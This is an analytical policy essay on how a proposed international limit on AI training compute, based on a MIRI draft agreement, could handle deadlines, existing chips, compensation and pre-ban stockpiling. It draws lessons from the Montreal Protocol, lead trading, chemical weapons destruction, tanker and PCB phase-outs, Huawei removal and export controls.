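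Besides giving developing countries later dates, the parties set up a Multilateral Fund, which became permanent in 1993, to help them change to other chemicals and equipment. The treaty acknowledges that these countries' ability to comply depends on that funding and on access to technology. A government that has taken all practicable steps but cannot comply because the help was inadequate may notify the secretariat. The other parties may not then start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the case. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries that join an agreement access to computing infrastructure for permitted uses. A clause modeled on the Montreal treaty would also excuse a country from some duties if the promised access did not arrive.

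The prohibition also had exceptions for essential uses. UNEP's *Decision IV/25* defines a use as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and if no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible. Asthma inhalers were a well-known example. Sixteen years after the general deadline for developed countries, UNEP was still recording decisions on exemptions, including one for CFC-113 in the Russian aerospace industry. But the parties set quantities for specified years, so applicants had to keep justifying their need for the chemical. An authority reviewing a large medical model could similarly ask whether an existing model or a smaller training run would be enough.

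The Montreal Protocol did not require anyone to discard existing equipment such as refrigerators. Its definition of a controlled substance excludes chemicals inside manufactured products, and its current text does not count recycled material as production. According to UNEP, when the parties brought the end of halon production forward to January 1994 at their 1992 meeting, they also urged one another to recover and recycle halons. Owners could refill fire-extinguishing systems with recycled halons. The treaty cut off new supply and let old equipment wear out. A similar restriction on chips would stop new deliveries, but every existing cluster could still be used to train models.

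A later schedule, for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), stops short of prohibition. HFCs replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Since 2019 most developed countries have had to limit them to 90% of a baseline. The limit fell to 60% in 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029, 20% in 2034 and 15% in 2036, where it stays. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports that 164 parties have ratified the amendment that set this schedule and that the reduction is on track. Permanently allowing 15% avoids arguments about whether each use is essential. A permanent allowance would be risky for AI training, because the same amount of compute could be used to train more capable models each year.

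The results are good. In 2013, UNEP reported that all 183 parties that had submitted data were fully complying. Governments supplied that data themselves, and scientists later traced emissions of one CFC to illegal production. Atmospheric measurements are stronger evidence. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the levels before the ozone hole. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

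The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a weak first stage can become stricter if the treaty provides for regular reviews and decisions that bind all parties. It is weaker evidence that this would happen with AI. Governments accelerated the schedule while industry was finding substitutes for CFCs, and chemical companies could profit from selling them. AI companies have no comparable substitute for a large training run, so the second round of negotiations could be harder than the first.

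### Trading lead and trading compute

The Montreal Protocol allows countries to transfer production allowances to each other if their combined output stays within the limits. The United States used trading more extensively to remove lead from petrol. From late 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency limited refiners to an average of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. A refiner that used less could sell the difference to one that used more. The agency lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986, a total reduction of 91% in little more than six months.

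Refiners could bear such a steep cut because they could also bank the rights they did not use during 1985 and use them until the end of 1987. Suppose a refinery made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in the third quarter of 1985, which entitled it to use 50 million grams of lead. If it used only 30 million, it could bank the other 20 million. In the first quarter of 1986, the same output entitled it to just 10 million grams, but with the banked rights it could again use 30 million and had three more months to install equipment. The agency expected banking alone to save refiners more than $200 million. Banking did not increase the total amount of lead, and some of the reduction came earlier than the law required. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

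Christoph's 2026 proposal, published by the World Economic Forum, would apply the idea to training. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them in a given period. Developers would need permits in units of compute, which they could buy from one another. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. Christoph gives no numbers, but as an illustration, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need permits for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a multiplier of 2. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and income from permit auctions could pay for auditors in poorer countries.

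The scheme is attractive because safety work would reduce a developer's costs. Trading would also let developers find the cheapest way to stay under the cap, and the regulator could lower the cap on announced dates. Christoph compares the scheme to the European carbon market, where regulators tightened the cap after a bad start and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%. He admits that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split runs to stay below the threshold, and that monitoring could turn into government surveillance.

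Such permits have a more serious problem when used against the risks that worry MIRI. The harm from lead depended mainly on how much people absorbed, so it mattered little which refinery used a given gram. With AI, ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP may be much less dangerous than one run of 10²⁶, yet both use the same amount of the cap. Trading would let the richest developer buy everyone else's permits for a single enormous run, and banking would let it save them for several years first. A permit system therefore needs a separate limit on the size of each run and permits that expire soon.

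Another problem is that the multipliers would depend on evaluators' judgment of a model that did not exist yet, whereas ozone-depleting potential is a measured property of a chemical. Before a run, evaluators could judge only the developer's safeguards and its earlier models. If they became more generous over time, actual training would increase without any change in the cap. For instance, if the average multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, developers could do twice as much training. Permits could distribute a shrinking total below a hard limit, but they cannot replace that limit.

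### What happens when a deadline outruns capacity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in April 1997, set percentages as well as dates. Countries had to declare any weapons in the most dangerous category and had two years to test a plant for destroying them. They then had to destroy 1% of these weapons within three years of the Convention's entry into force, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. The Convention allowed extensions of the final deadline until April 2012.

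The two largest owners missed even that date. Russia, which had declared about 40,000 tonnes, opened its first destruction plant in December 2002 and had destroyed 1% of its stockpile by 2003, three years late. It finished in September 2017. The United States, which had declared about 28,000 tonnes, met the early targets but reached the 45% target in 2007 instead of 2004. It had destroyed about 90% by April 2012 and finished in July 2023.

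Money, local opposition and legal limits held the two countries back more than any shortage of weapons experts did. Russia lacked money and relied partly on foreign aid to build its plants. In the United States, people who lived near the depots objected to incineration, and Congress ordered the army to look for other methods. American law also prohibited moving the weapons across state lines, so the army needed a way to destroy them at each site. The last two American plants began work after the 2012 deadline, which the negotiators had set without any control over when plants would get planning permission.

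The intermediate percentages were still useful. They made Russia's delay obvious by 2000, seven years before the original final deadline, which gave other governments time to help pay for the plants. When it became clear that both countries would also miss the 2012 deadline, the parties required new completion dates and regular reports rather than declaring the treaty broken. Both countries eventually destroyed everything they had declared.

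The other parties could safely be this patient because inspectors could check that weapons in a sealed depot stayed there. A missed deadline is more dangerous with chips, because their owner can use them to train a prohibited model until an inspector arrives. A restriction on AI should therefore state what happens to a cluster whose owner misses the deadline. The simplest rule is that the owner must keep it switched off and under seal until the inspectors are ready.

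### MIRI's six stages and the 120-day deadline

Scher and colleagues offer six stages as one hypothetical path, without recommending it:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, begin to track chips and start research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other of major training runs.
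3. They negotiate the limits and test methods of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world introduces superintelligence safely.

The outline gives no dates for its stages and no test for moving from one to the next. Leaving the start of negotiations undated is reasonable, because it depends on governments that are not yet willing to negotiate. The lack of dates is harder to defend once they have signed an agreement, because two governments could exchange annual reports for ten years and still truthfully say that they were in the second stage.

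The stages also concern diplomacy more than limits on AI. Developers may train models of any size during the first three stages. The fourth then caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP in one step, about 1/500 of the compute used in the largest runs by 2025. The Montreal Protocol's freeze took effect within two years of signing. A comparable freeze on the largest training runs in the second stage would be easy to check, since the two countries would already be notifying each other of such runs. It would also give them some experience of enforcing a limit before they had to enforce a severe one.

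Article V of the draft gives each country 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to locate, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities. An appendix to the same draft sets a slower timetable. Authorities begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, and should have found those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They have until the second year to find the remaining clusters above 16, so a country that followed the appendix exactly would be violating the agreement from day 121.

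The appendix is the more realistic of the two. Most AI chips are in relatively few large data centres, so the authorities would bring the majority under supervision within days. But clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, and according to the notes on Article V, moving chips could take longer than finding them because someone might first have to build space for them. This repeats the mistake of the chemical weapons deadlines, although a server room is much easier to build than a plant that destroys nerve gas.

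The slower timetable leaves gaps that can be estimated from the draft's figures, which assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half speed.

| Hidden cluster of just under | Authorities should find it by | Time for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Possible runs before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 10 | 1.2 days | 8 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Day 100 | 12 days | 8 |
| 100 H100-equivalents | End of year 2 | 117 days | 6 |

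Each of these owners could reach the prohibited amount several times before the authorities were due to find the cluster. But owners must report their clusters from the first day, so only someone willing to break the law could exploit this delay. Illegal post-training is the greater worry, as it is with clusters of 16 chips. A hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach the post-training limit in about 12 days, and could do so about 60 times in two years.

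A short deadline also depends on much of the work already being complete. Scher and colleagues want domestic authorities to be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and to have prepared buildings and trained staff, before the agreement enters into force. These tasks belong to the early stages, which have no dates. If governments neglected them, inspectors would not know where to go when the 120 days began.

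Separate deadlines for reporting, inspecting and moving chips would solve most of this. Owners can report a cluster within weeks because they know what they have. Inspectors need longer to visit the small sites, and moving chips can take as long as building a place to put them. Only the deadline for moving chips needs to allow extensions, and an owner who asks for one should have to keep the chips switched off and sealed until they are moved.

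## Dealing with chips and data centres that already exist

When a restriction takes effect, all the chips that could be used to violate it will already be in someone's possession. MIRI's draft lets owners keep their chips under supervision. A government could instead leave existing chips alone, buy them, or order their removal. Regulators have tried versions of all these approaches with power plants, ships, transformers and telephone networks.

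### Whether rules for new chips would be enough

The cheapest rule covers only chips made after the cut-off date. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that such a rule would be enough, and wants manufacturers to build verification hardware into new AI chips. He accepts that older chips will keep running for a substantial period, but expects their share of the world's computing power to shrink. He notes that the Montreal Protocol and the phase-out of leaded petrol also allowed long transitions.

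He is right about the share. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that companies have sold AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, when buyers installed 2.7 times as much new computing power as in 2024. These figures imply that about 10 million of the 15 million date from 2025, 3.7 million from 2024 and 1.3 million from earlier years. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years.

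Suppose a rule had covered all chips sold from January 2026 and exempted the 15 million sold before. Suppose also that the number of working chips keeps tripling, that chips last five years after the year of sale, and that all those sold before 2024 stop working at the end of 2028.

| End of year | All working chips (million H100-equivalents) | Exempt chips still working (million) | Exempt share | Clusters of 100,000 that the exempt chips could fill |
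|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 150 |
| 2026 | 45 | 15 | 33% | 150 |
| 2027 | 135 | 15 | 11% | 150 |
| 2028 | 405 | 13.7 | 3.4% | 137 |
| 2029 | 1,215 | 10 | 0.8% | 100 |

By the end of 2029, exempt chips make up less than 1% of the total. They could still fill 100 clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and one such cluster can match the largest training runs up to 2025 in about two months if it uses 8-bit numbers. Their share would have to fall below 0.01% to leave too few for even one cluster of that size. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 chips less than four months.

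The growth rate hardly affects this result. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's work, puts growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1). The exempt share at the end of 2028 would be 4.6% at the low end and 1.3% at the high end. In both cases, 13.7 million exempt chips would still be working. Capacity will probably not keep tripling every year until 2029, and slower growth would leave the exempt chips with a larger share.

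If chips lasted only three years, the exempt ones would be gone by the end of 2028. But the range of three to six years applies to a market in which owners can replace old chips with better ones. Owners who cannot get new chips, or can get them only by accepting inspections, have a reason to keep the old ones running. Retired chips can also return to use through second-hand dealers. If 1% of the 15 million H100-equivalents did so, that would be 150,000.

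The purpose of a rule determines whether the share or the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters. Gomes's first rules would record large training runs and make chips report regularly, without limiting what anyone may train. An authority that wants a general view of AI development can tolerate a 3% gap in monitoring. And if developers may train ever larger models on new chips, a run on old chips will soon be far behind the best models. An authority enforcing a prohibition cannot rely on this, because the largest lawful run stays the same size while better methods get more out of the old chips. Scher and colleagues therefore reject a plan that monitors only new chips, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored ones.

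Setting the cut-off date a year later would raise the exempt stock from 15 million to 45 million H100-equivalents if the stock grew at the same rate in 2026 as in 2025. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An authority could therefore reach most of the existing stock through these five companies, but the other 29% would still be more than 4 million H100-equivalents.

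### The options and what they cost

| Treatment of existing chips | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | Almost nothing at first | The chips remain available for prohibited training, and owners have a reason to keep them longer |
| Exemption if registered | Paperwork for owners and staff to check it | The authority knows where the chips are but not what they compute |
| Continued use under monitoring | Inspectors, secure buildings and moving small clusters | The owner still has the chips if monitoring breaks down |
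| Retrofit (adding controls to existing chips) | Engineering work and time out of service | Nobody has yet shown controls that a capable government could not defeat |
| Removal by age | Loss of the chips' remaining useful life | The slowest chips go first |
| Purchase by the state | Public money | Owners who plan to break the rules will not sell |
| Removal by a fixed date | Replacement and disposal within a short period | The date slips if replacements or money are lacking |

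A designer can combine these options by cluster size. For example, large sites could keep operating under monitoring while the state offered to buy chips from small owners who did not want to move them. Almost any combination also needs registration.

Retrofitting would let owners keep their chips where they are. Some existing chips have secure components that could report their location after a software update. Private owners could decline the update, but Scher and colleagues see location reporting as a useful extra check on them. They do not expect it to stop a government. They think adding stronger controls to old chips could take one to two years once engineers have developed the controls and authorities know where the chips are, compared with an estimate of about four years for producing new chips with the controls built in.

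### American power plants and full exemption

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 shows what can happen when a law exempts old equipment without an end date. Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency limited coal-fired power plants whose construction began after 17 August 1971 to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel. Stricter rules at the end of the 1970s in effect required most new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust. Older plants had to meet only their state's requirements, which were often much looser.

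Legislators expected the old plants to close as they wore out, but the rules made new plants more expensive, so repairing old ones became more attractive. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, 1993) studied 44 electric utilities between 1969 and 1983 and found that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of generating equipment by about three years. It found no statistically significant effect on total emissions, so the evidence that owners kept plants longer is stronger than the evidence that this increased pollution.

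The old plants nevertheless remained much dirtier than the new ones for decades. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that fossil-fuel units from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75% of its sulphur dioxide. They emitted about 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide per megawatt-hour as newer units.

A plant lost the exemption if its owner made a change that increased emissions, unless the work was routine maintenance. Owners replaced large components and called it maintenance. In 1999 the government sued seven utilities over such work, and in 2007 courts were still deciding which changes ended the exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that owners invested less in plants at greater risk of losing the exemption, but found no clear change in emissions or fuel efficiency.

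Congress eventually regulated the old power plants directly. From 1995, a national cap on sulphur dioxide covered 110 of the largest emitters, and in 2000 it expanded to nearly all fossil-fuel plants above 25 megawatts, whatever their age. An exemption for existing AI chips could avoid the need for a second law by ending on a date written into the original rule. It should also limit a site's total computing speed to its level on the cut-off date for qualifying, because that total is easier to check than whether someone replaced a chip for maintenance or to gain speed.

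### Oil tankers and retirement by age

Governments retired single-hull oil tankers by age. These ships have one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the United States required double hulls for new tankers and set dates for retiring the old ones. The International Maritime Organization followed in 1992 with rules that required double hulls on tankers ordered from July 1993 and generally gave large existing tankers until they were 25 or 30 years old to comply, depending on their design. Owners knew the deadline many years ahead, and shipyards did not have to replace the entire fleet at once.

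Two accidents showed that the timetable was too slow. After the *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, governments brought the dates forward. But the *Prestige*, which broke up off Spain in 2002 at 26 years old, could still have sailed until 2005 under the new dates. Governments tightened the schedule again in 2003. Large tankers of the oldest design had to leave service by 2005. For other single-hull tankers of at least 5,000 tonnes' carrying capacity, the deadline depended on the year of delivery. Those delivered in 1978 and 1979 had to leave service in 2006, for example, and those delivered in 1984 or later in 2010.

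Even then, the country where a ship was registered could let some tankers continue after 2010 if they passed a structural survey, but only until 2015 or until they were 25 years old, whichever came first. Other countries could refuse to let those ships into their ports, so a cautious country could protect its own coast without persuading everyone else to abolish the exception. A similar right would help little with AI, because a model trained abroad can do damage in a country without physically entering it.

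Age is also a poor guide to which chips to remove. Retiring the oldest ships first removed much of the danger early because old hulls are more likely to be corroded, but the newest AI chips are usually the fastest and the most useful for large training runs. Under a five-year limit, chips from 2022 would be retired three years before the far more numerous chips from 2025. Cluster size is a better criterion, and Scher and colleagues would accordingly secure the largest clusters first.

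Owners converted some of the retired tankers into ore carriers or floating oil stores instead of scrapping them. Chips are even easier to repurpose, and the change is easier to reverse, because a cluster can switch from training to inference and back without being physically rebuilt.

### PCBs and a distant deadline

PCBs are toxic oils that manufacturers once used widely in electrical transformers and capacitors. They break down very slowly and accumulate in animals and people. The Stockholm Convention, which entered into force in 2004, requires countries to stop using the remaining PCBs in equipment by 2025 and to make determined efforts to manage the resulting waste safely by 2028.

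The first date gave owners 21 years, long enough for many transformers to wear out. The Convention requires countries to make determined efforts to find and remove equipment containing more than 0.05% PCBs and more than five litres of liquid, giving priority to concentrations above 10%. For concentrations down to 0.005%, they need only try. Until removal, owners may use PCBs only in intact equipment that does not leak, and not where people produce or process food.

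Melymuk and colleagues (2022) judged in *Persistent Problem* that at most 30% of countries were on track for the 2028 goal. More than 10 million tonnes of PCB-containing material remained, mostly in countries that could not treat it. Czechia and Ontario had cut their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in ten years and were close to the goal, so a government with a good inventory and somewhere to send the waste could meet the target.

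The Stockholm Convention sets no interim percentages for removing equipment containing polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) from use before 2025, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets them for destroying stockpiles. The Stockholm Convention requires progress reports every five years, but a country could submit several of these before missing a binding date. A transformer's owner may not know whether it contains PCBs without testing the oil. Chips are easier to identify because manufacturers and distributors have recent sales records.

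The separate date for waste is worth copying. Taking a transformer out of service does not destroy the PCBs in it, and a chip in storage can be put back into a server. A rule that counts chips as removed once they are switched off would leave a large reserve of working chips for anyone who later decided to break the rule.

### Huawei equipment and a fixed date

Britain used separate dates for buying, installing and removing telephone equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. In January 2020 the government decided to exclude Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. Six months later, after American sanctions had made the company's chip supply uncertain, ministers decided to remove all its equipment from 5G networks.

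| Rule for British 5G networks | Date |
|---|---|
| No more purchases of Huawei equipment | After December 2020 |
| No more installation | After September 2021 |
| No Huawei equipment in the network core | January 2023, later moved to December 2023 |
| No Huawei equipment anywhere in the 5G network | End of 2027 |

The nine months between the purchase and installation cutoffs let operators install equipment they had already bought, although they then had to remove it by 2027. If both cutoffs had fallen on the same date, operators would have been left with equipment they could not install. A longer gap would have increased the amount to remove.

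The government estimated that its decisions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. BT, the largest operator, estimated its own cost at about £500 million. Operators had to pay for the replacement themselves. The government extended the deadline for removing Huawei equipment from the core, the part of the network that directs all traffic, because the pandemic and supply problems had slowed the work. BT still missed the new deadline for a small part of its older services. The delays were a matter of months on work the operators had known about for years, and most of the core equipment had been removed by then.

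The United States promised compensation, which caused a different delay. Congress passed a law in March 2020 to reimburse smaller operators for replacing equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and later provided $1.9 billion. The programme was open to companies with up to 10 million customers and covered equipment obtained by 30 June 2020. Approved claims came to about $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, could initially pay only about 40% of each company's approved costs.

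Operators normally had one year to finish after receiving their first payment. Many were small rural companies that could not cover the other 60%, so the commission granted repeated six-month extensions. Congress let it borrow the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024, more than four years after passing the law. In the meantime, some of the equipment that Congress considered a national security threat stayed in use because there wasn't enough money to replace it.

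Britain could make operators bear the cost because most were large companies and they had seven years to adapt. Large data-centre owners could probably bear similar costs. A university with 64 chips is more like a rural telephone company, and if the state orders it to give them up, the money to cover its costs should be available before the compliance period starts.

### Half-built data centres and upgrades

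A rule for existing sites also has to cover partly built ones. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that China was requiring state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove any foreign AI chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them. The authorities would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

A cutoff based on how complete a project is spares owners who have already spent the most. But a project that is 29% complete loses its chips while one at 31% may keep them, so owners near the cutoff have a strong reason to build quickly or dispute the measurement. A site can also be 80% complete by floor area and contain no chips. The number of chips delivered and paid for by a past date would be easier to verify and harder to change. It would also fit the rule's purpose better, since the building can be used for other computers.

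Senator Sanders's moratorium bill would treat half-built sites more severely. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would prohibit starting or continuing the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres once it took effect, so work would have to stop even on nearly finished buildings. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, workers' share of the gains, and the effects of data centres on electricity bills and the environment, and one of those laws had expressly ended it.

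Existing sites could continue to operate, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill does not define upgrading. Replacing a failed H100 with another H100 is presumably a repair, but it is unclear whether installing a faster chip would count as an upgrade. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A site that replaced its H100s with the same number of TPUv7s would more than double its capacity without a new building, and its owner could try the argument that the power companies used.

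Even the bill's supporters describe its effect on existing sites differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) refers to the construction or upgrading of "all new" projects, which is narrower than the bill. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the congresswoman's office, describes a ban on new data centres and on expanding existing ones. Expansion suggests more space or power, whereas an upgrade could happen inside a single server. An owner trying to comply should rely on the bill's text, and Congress would need to add a definition.

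The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", another term it leaves undefined. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 20 megawatts is enough for about 14,000 H100s. Running at half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two weeks. The moratorium would not stop an existing site from doing this, because it limits construction but not training.

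The bill would also give the government little information about AI training. The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each site's water, energy, noise, wages and finances, but the reports would not have to include the number of chips or the models trained on them. The bill mainly addresses data centres' effects on their neighbours and workers. It would limit AI training slowly, because it would stop the supply of new capacity but leave existing capacity in use.

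The House version had 20 co-sponsors by November, all Democrats, according to Live Trading News' *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*. Other American proposals mostly spare existing sites. The House Democrats who renewed the call for a national moratorium that month wanted to stop new data centre development, Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. New Mexico legislators are considering a pause, possibly 18 months long, on new large sites, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, expected local measures to leave most existing projects alone, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. Such limits may protect a town's water supply, but they favour established owners over anyone who has yet to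 build.

### Monitoring and destruction in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues propose regulating how people use existing chips without changing who owns them. Small clusters would have to move, while data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay if their owners can secure them against tampering and theft. The appendix does not specify what happens to sites between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. A sensible rule would let such a site stay if its owner paid for the security and inspectors could reach it easily.

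The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. It also calls on countries to keep AI chips apart from most other computers, so that inspectors can more easily tell what the chips are doing. Many data centres currently mix the two, and Scher and colleagues concede that separating them might cause more inconvenience than it saves.

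The draft treats broken, surplus and retired chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, and it bans salvaging or reselling their components without permission. Suppose an owner with 10,000 chips reports 300 as broken and sells them for parts. If a repair shop can restore half of them, the buyer has 150 working chips that no inspector knows about. Under the draft, the owner would have to store the 300 securely and account for them until someone witnesses their destruction. Governments could reduce this burden by buying broken chips cheaply.

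Even with better inspections, a government that left a monitoring agreement or expelled the inspectors would still have its chips and could start a prohibited training run at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries had instead dismantled their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others much more time to respond. They still prefer monitoring because it allows inference on existing models to continue, and they rely on other countries to act quickly against a violation.

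Destroying all AI chips would take away services that people already use, and few governments would agree to it. A compromise would be to destroy chips only at the end of their normal lives and limit their replacement, so that the stock shrinks. Limiting replacement would require a cap on new production, which Scher and colleagues treat as optional.

### Compensation

The amount of compensation depends first on whether the state takes the chips or only limits their use. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Scher and colleagues mention such takings as a possible legal route for centralising chips. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that the duty to pay applies to movable goods as well as land, so the government would very probably have to pay for any chips it seized.

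An owner who could still use chips for inference would have a weaker claim to compensation than one who had to surrender them. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those acquired before the law protected the birds. The owners could still keep and exhibit them. In 2002 the Court also held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to payment. The moratorium bill contains no compensation clause, and owners of half-finished buildings would probably sue, particularly since the moratorium has no end date.

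Buying the entire stock would be extremely expensive. Nvidia sold about $264 billion of computing products between February 2022 and October 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. That total excludes other manufacturers' products, buildings, most network equipment and everything sold since. Buying chips only from small owners is more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $25,600 on average in 2025. At that price, 1% of the stock of 15 million H100-equivalents would cost $3.8 billion, somewhat less than the American programme for replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

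The price also affects when owners sell. If the state pays the market value after a ban on large training runs, owners may receive little, because the ban will have reduced demand for the fastest chips. If it always pays the original price, owners will wait and use their chips for as long as they can. A price that falls by a fixed amount each year avoids both problems. For example, if the price fell to zero over five years, a chip that cost $25,600 would bring $20,480 after one year and $10,240 after three. Only chips bought before a past date should qualify, as in the American programme, or people will buy more to sell to the state.

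Scher and colleagues also suggest rewarding owners who keep their chips but move them to the monitored facility, for instance by subsidising their electricity there. This would cost much less than buying the chips and might suit a university that needs them for permitted research. It would not compensate a developer who had a cluster mainly to train models that are now illegal.

That developer may not own the chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power on long contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a restriction banned the training a developer had rented a cluster for, the developer might still owe years of rent, while the owner lost nothing. If the state bought the cluster, it would pay the owner, and the developer would lose access. The law should specify whether such contracts end and how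 the owner and the developer divide any payment.

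## Purchases and training runs before the cut-off date

If a rule exempts chips bought before a cut-off date, people who expect the rule have a reason to buy early, because exempt chips will be worth more than identical ones bought later. A long wait between the first warning and the cut-off date gives them more time to do so. Developers who expect a ban on large training runs have a similar reason to finish one before the ban takes effect.

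Buying chips early costs money, so not every company will do it. Suppose a company will need a chip in six months and could buy it now for $25,600. If chips lose 30% of their value in a year, buying now costs the company about $3,840 in lost value. If exempt chips would sell for $12,800 more than others once the rule passed, buying early is worthwhile as long as the company thinks the rule has more than a 30% chance of passing. An exemption that lasted only two years would be worth less than a permanent one, so fewer companies would buy early.

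### American assault weapons and magazines

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic assault weapons and of magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Owners could keep or sell existing ones. The Senate had voted for a version of the ban in November 1993, so manufacturers had ten months to prepare.

Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper evaluated the law for the US Justice Department in *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (1999). Factories made 203,578 guns of the main banned types in 1994, compared with an average of 91,137 a year from 1989 to 1993. The increase of about 112,000 was more than a normal year's production, although the 1994 total includes some modified versions that remained legal. Prices rose by more than 50% while Congress debated the ban, then fell back almost to their old level, so anyone who bought at the peak to resell probably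 lost money.

Production of assault weapons rose, but the ban still seems to have reduced their use in crime. In a 2004 follow-up, Koper found that their share of gun crimes fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities he studied. He found no such decline for large magazines, at least until the late 1990s. Americans already owned tens of millions of them, and importers added nearly five million old foreign ones between 1995 and 2000. The exemption for existing stock therefore weakened the ban more for magazines, which were already plentiful, than for assault weapons, which factories had rushed to produce.

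Koper expected the ban to have at most a small effect on gun violence. That is weak evidence against exempting existing assault weapons, because assault weapons had accounted for only 2% to 8% of gun crimes before the ban, so even a ban that covered every existing one could not have changed the total much.

### Chinese purchases ahead of export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links between chips and so stayed within the limits. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024.

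The US government extended its export restrictions to Nvidia's A800 chip in October 2023. It first allowed 30 days before the new rule took effect, but after six days it told Nvidia to comply immediately. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of orders for 2024. Buyers could use chips that had already arrived, but having placed an order did not exempt them from the rule.

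Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were also stockpiling high-bandwidth memory from Samsung because they expected American controls. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year. The United States announced the controls on 2 December and required compliance from 31 December, which left suppliers four more weeks to ship.

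Purchases of chipmaking tools also increased. China's share of ASML's machine sales went from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, while the Dutch government was preparing export restrictions that took full effect in January 2024. According to the industry association SEMI, spending on chipmaking equipment in China rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024. Fear of the controls explains only part of the increase. ASML said it was delivering machines that Chinese customers had ordered earlier, and much of the equipment was for older kinds of chips that the rules did not restrict.

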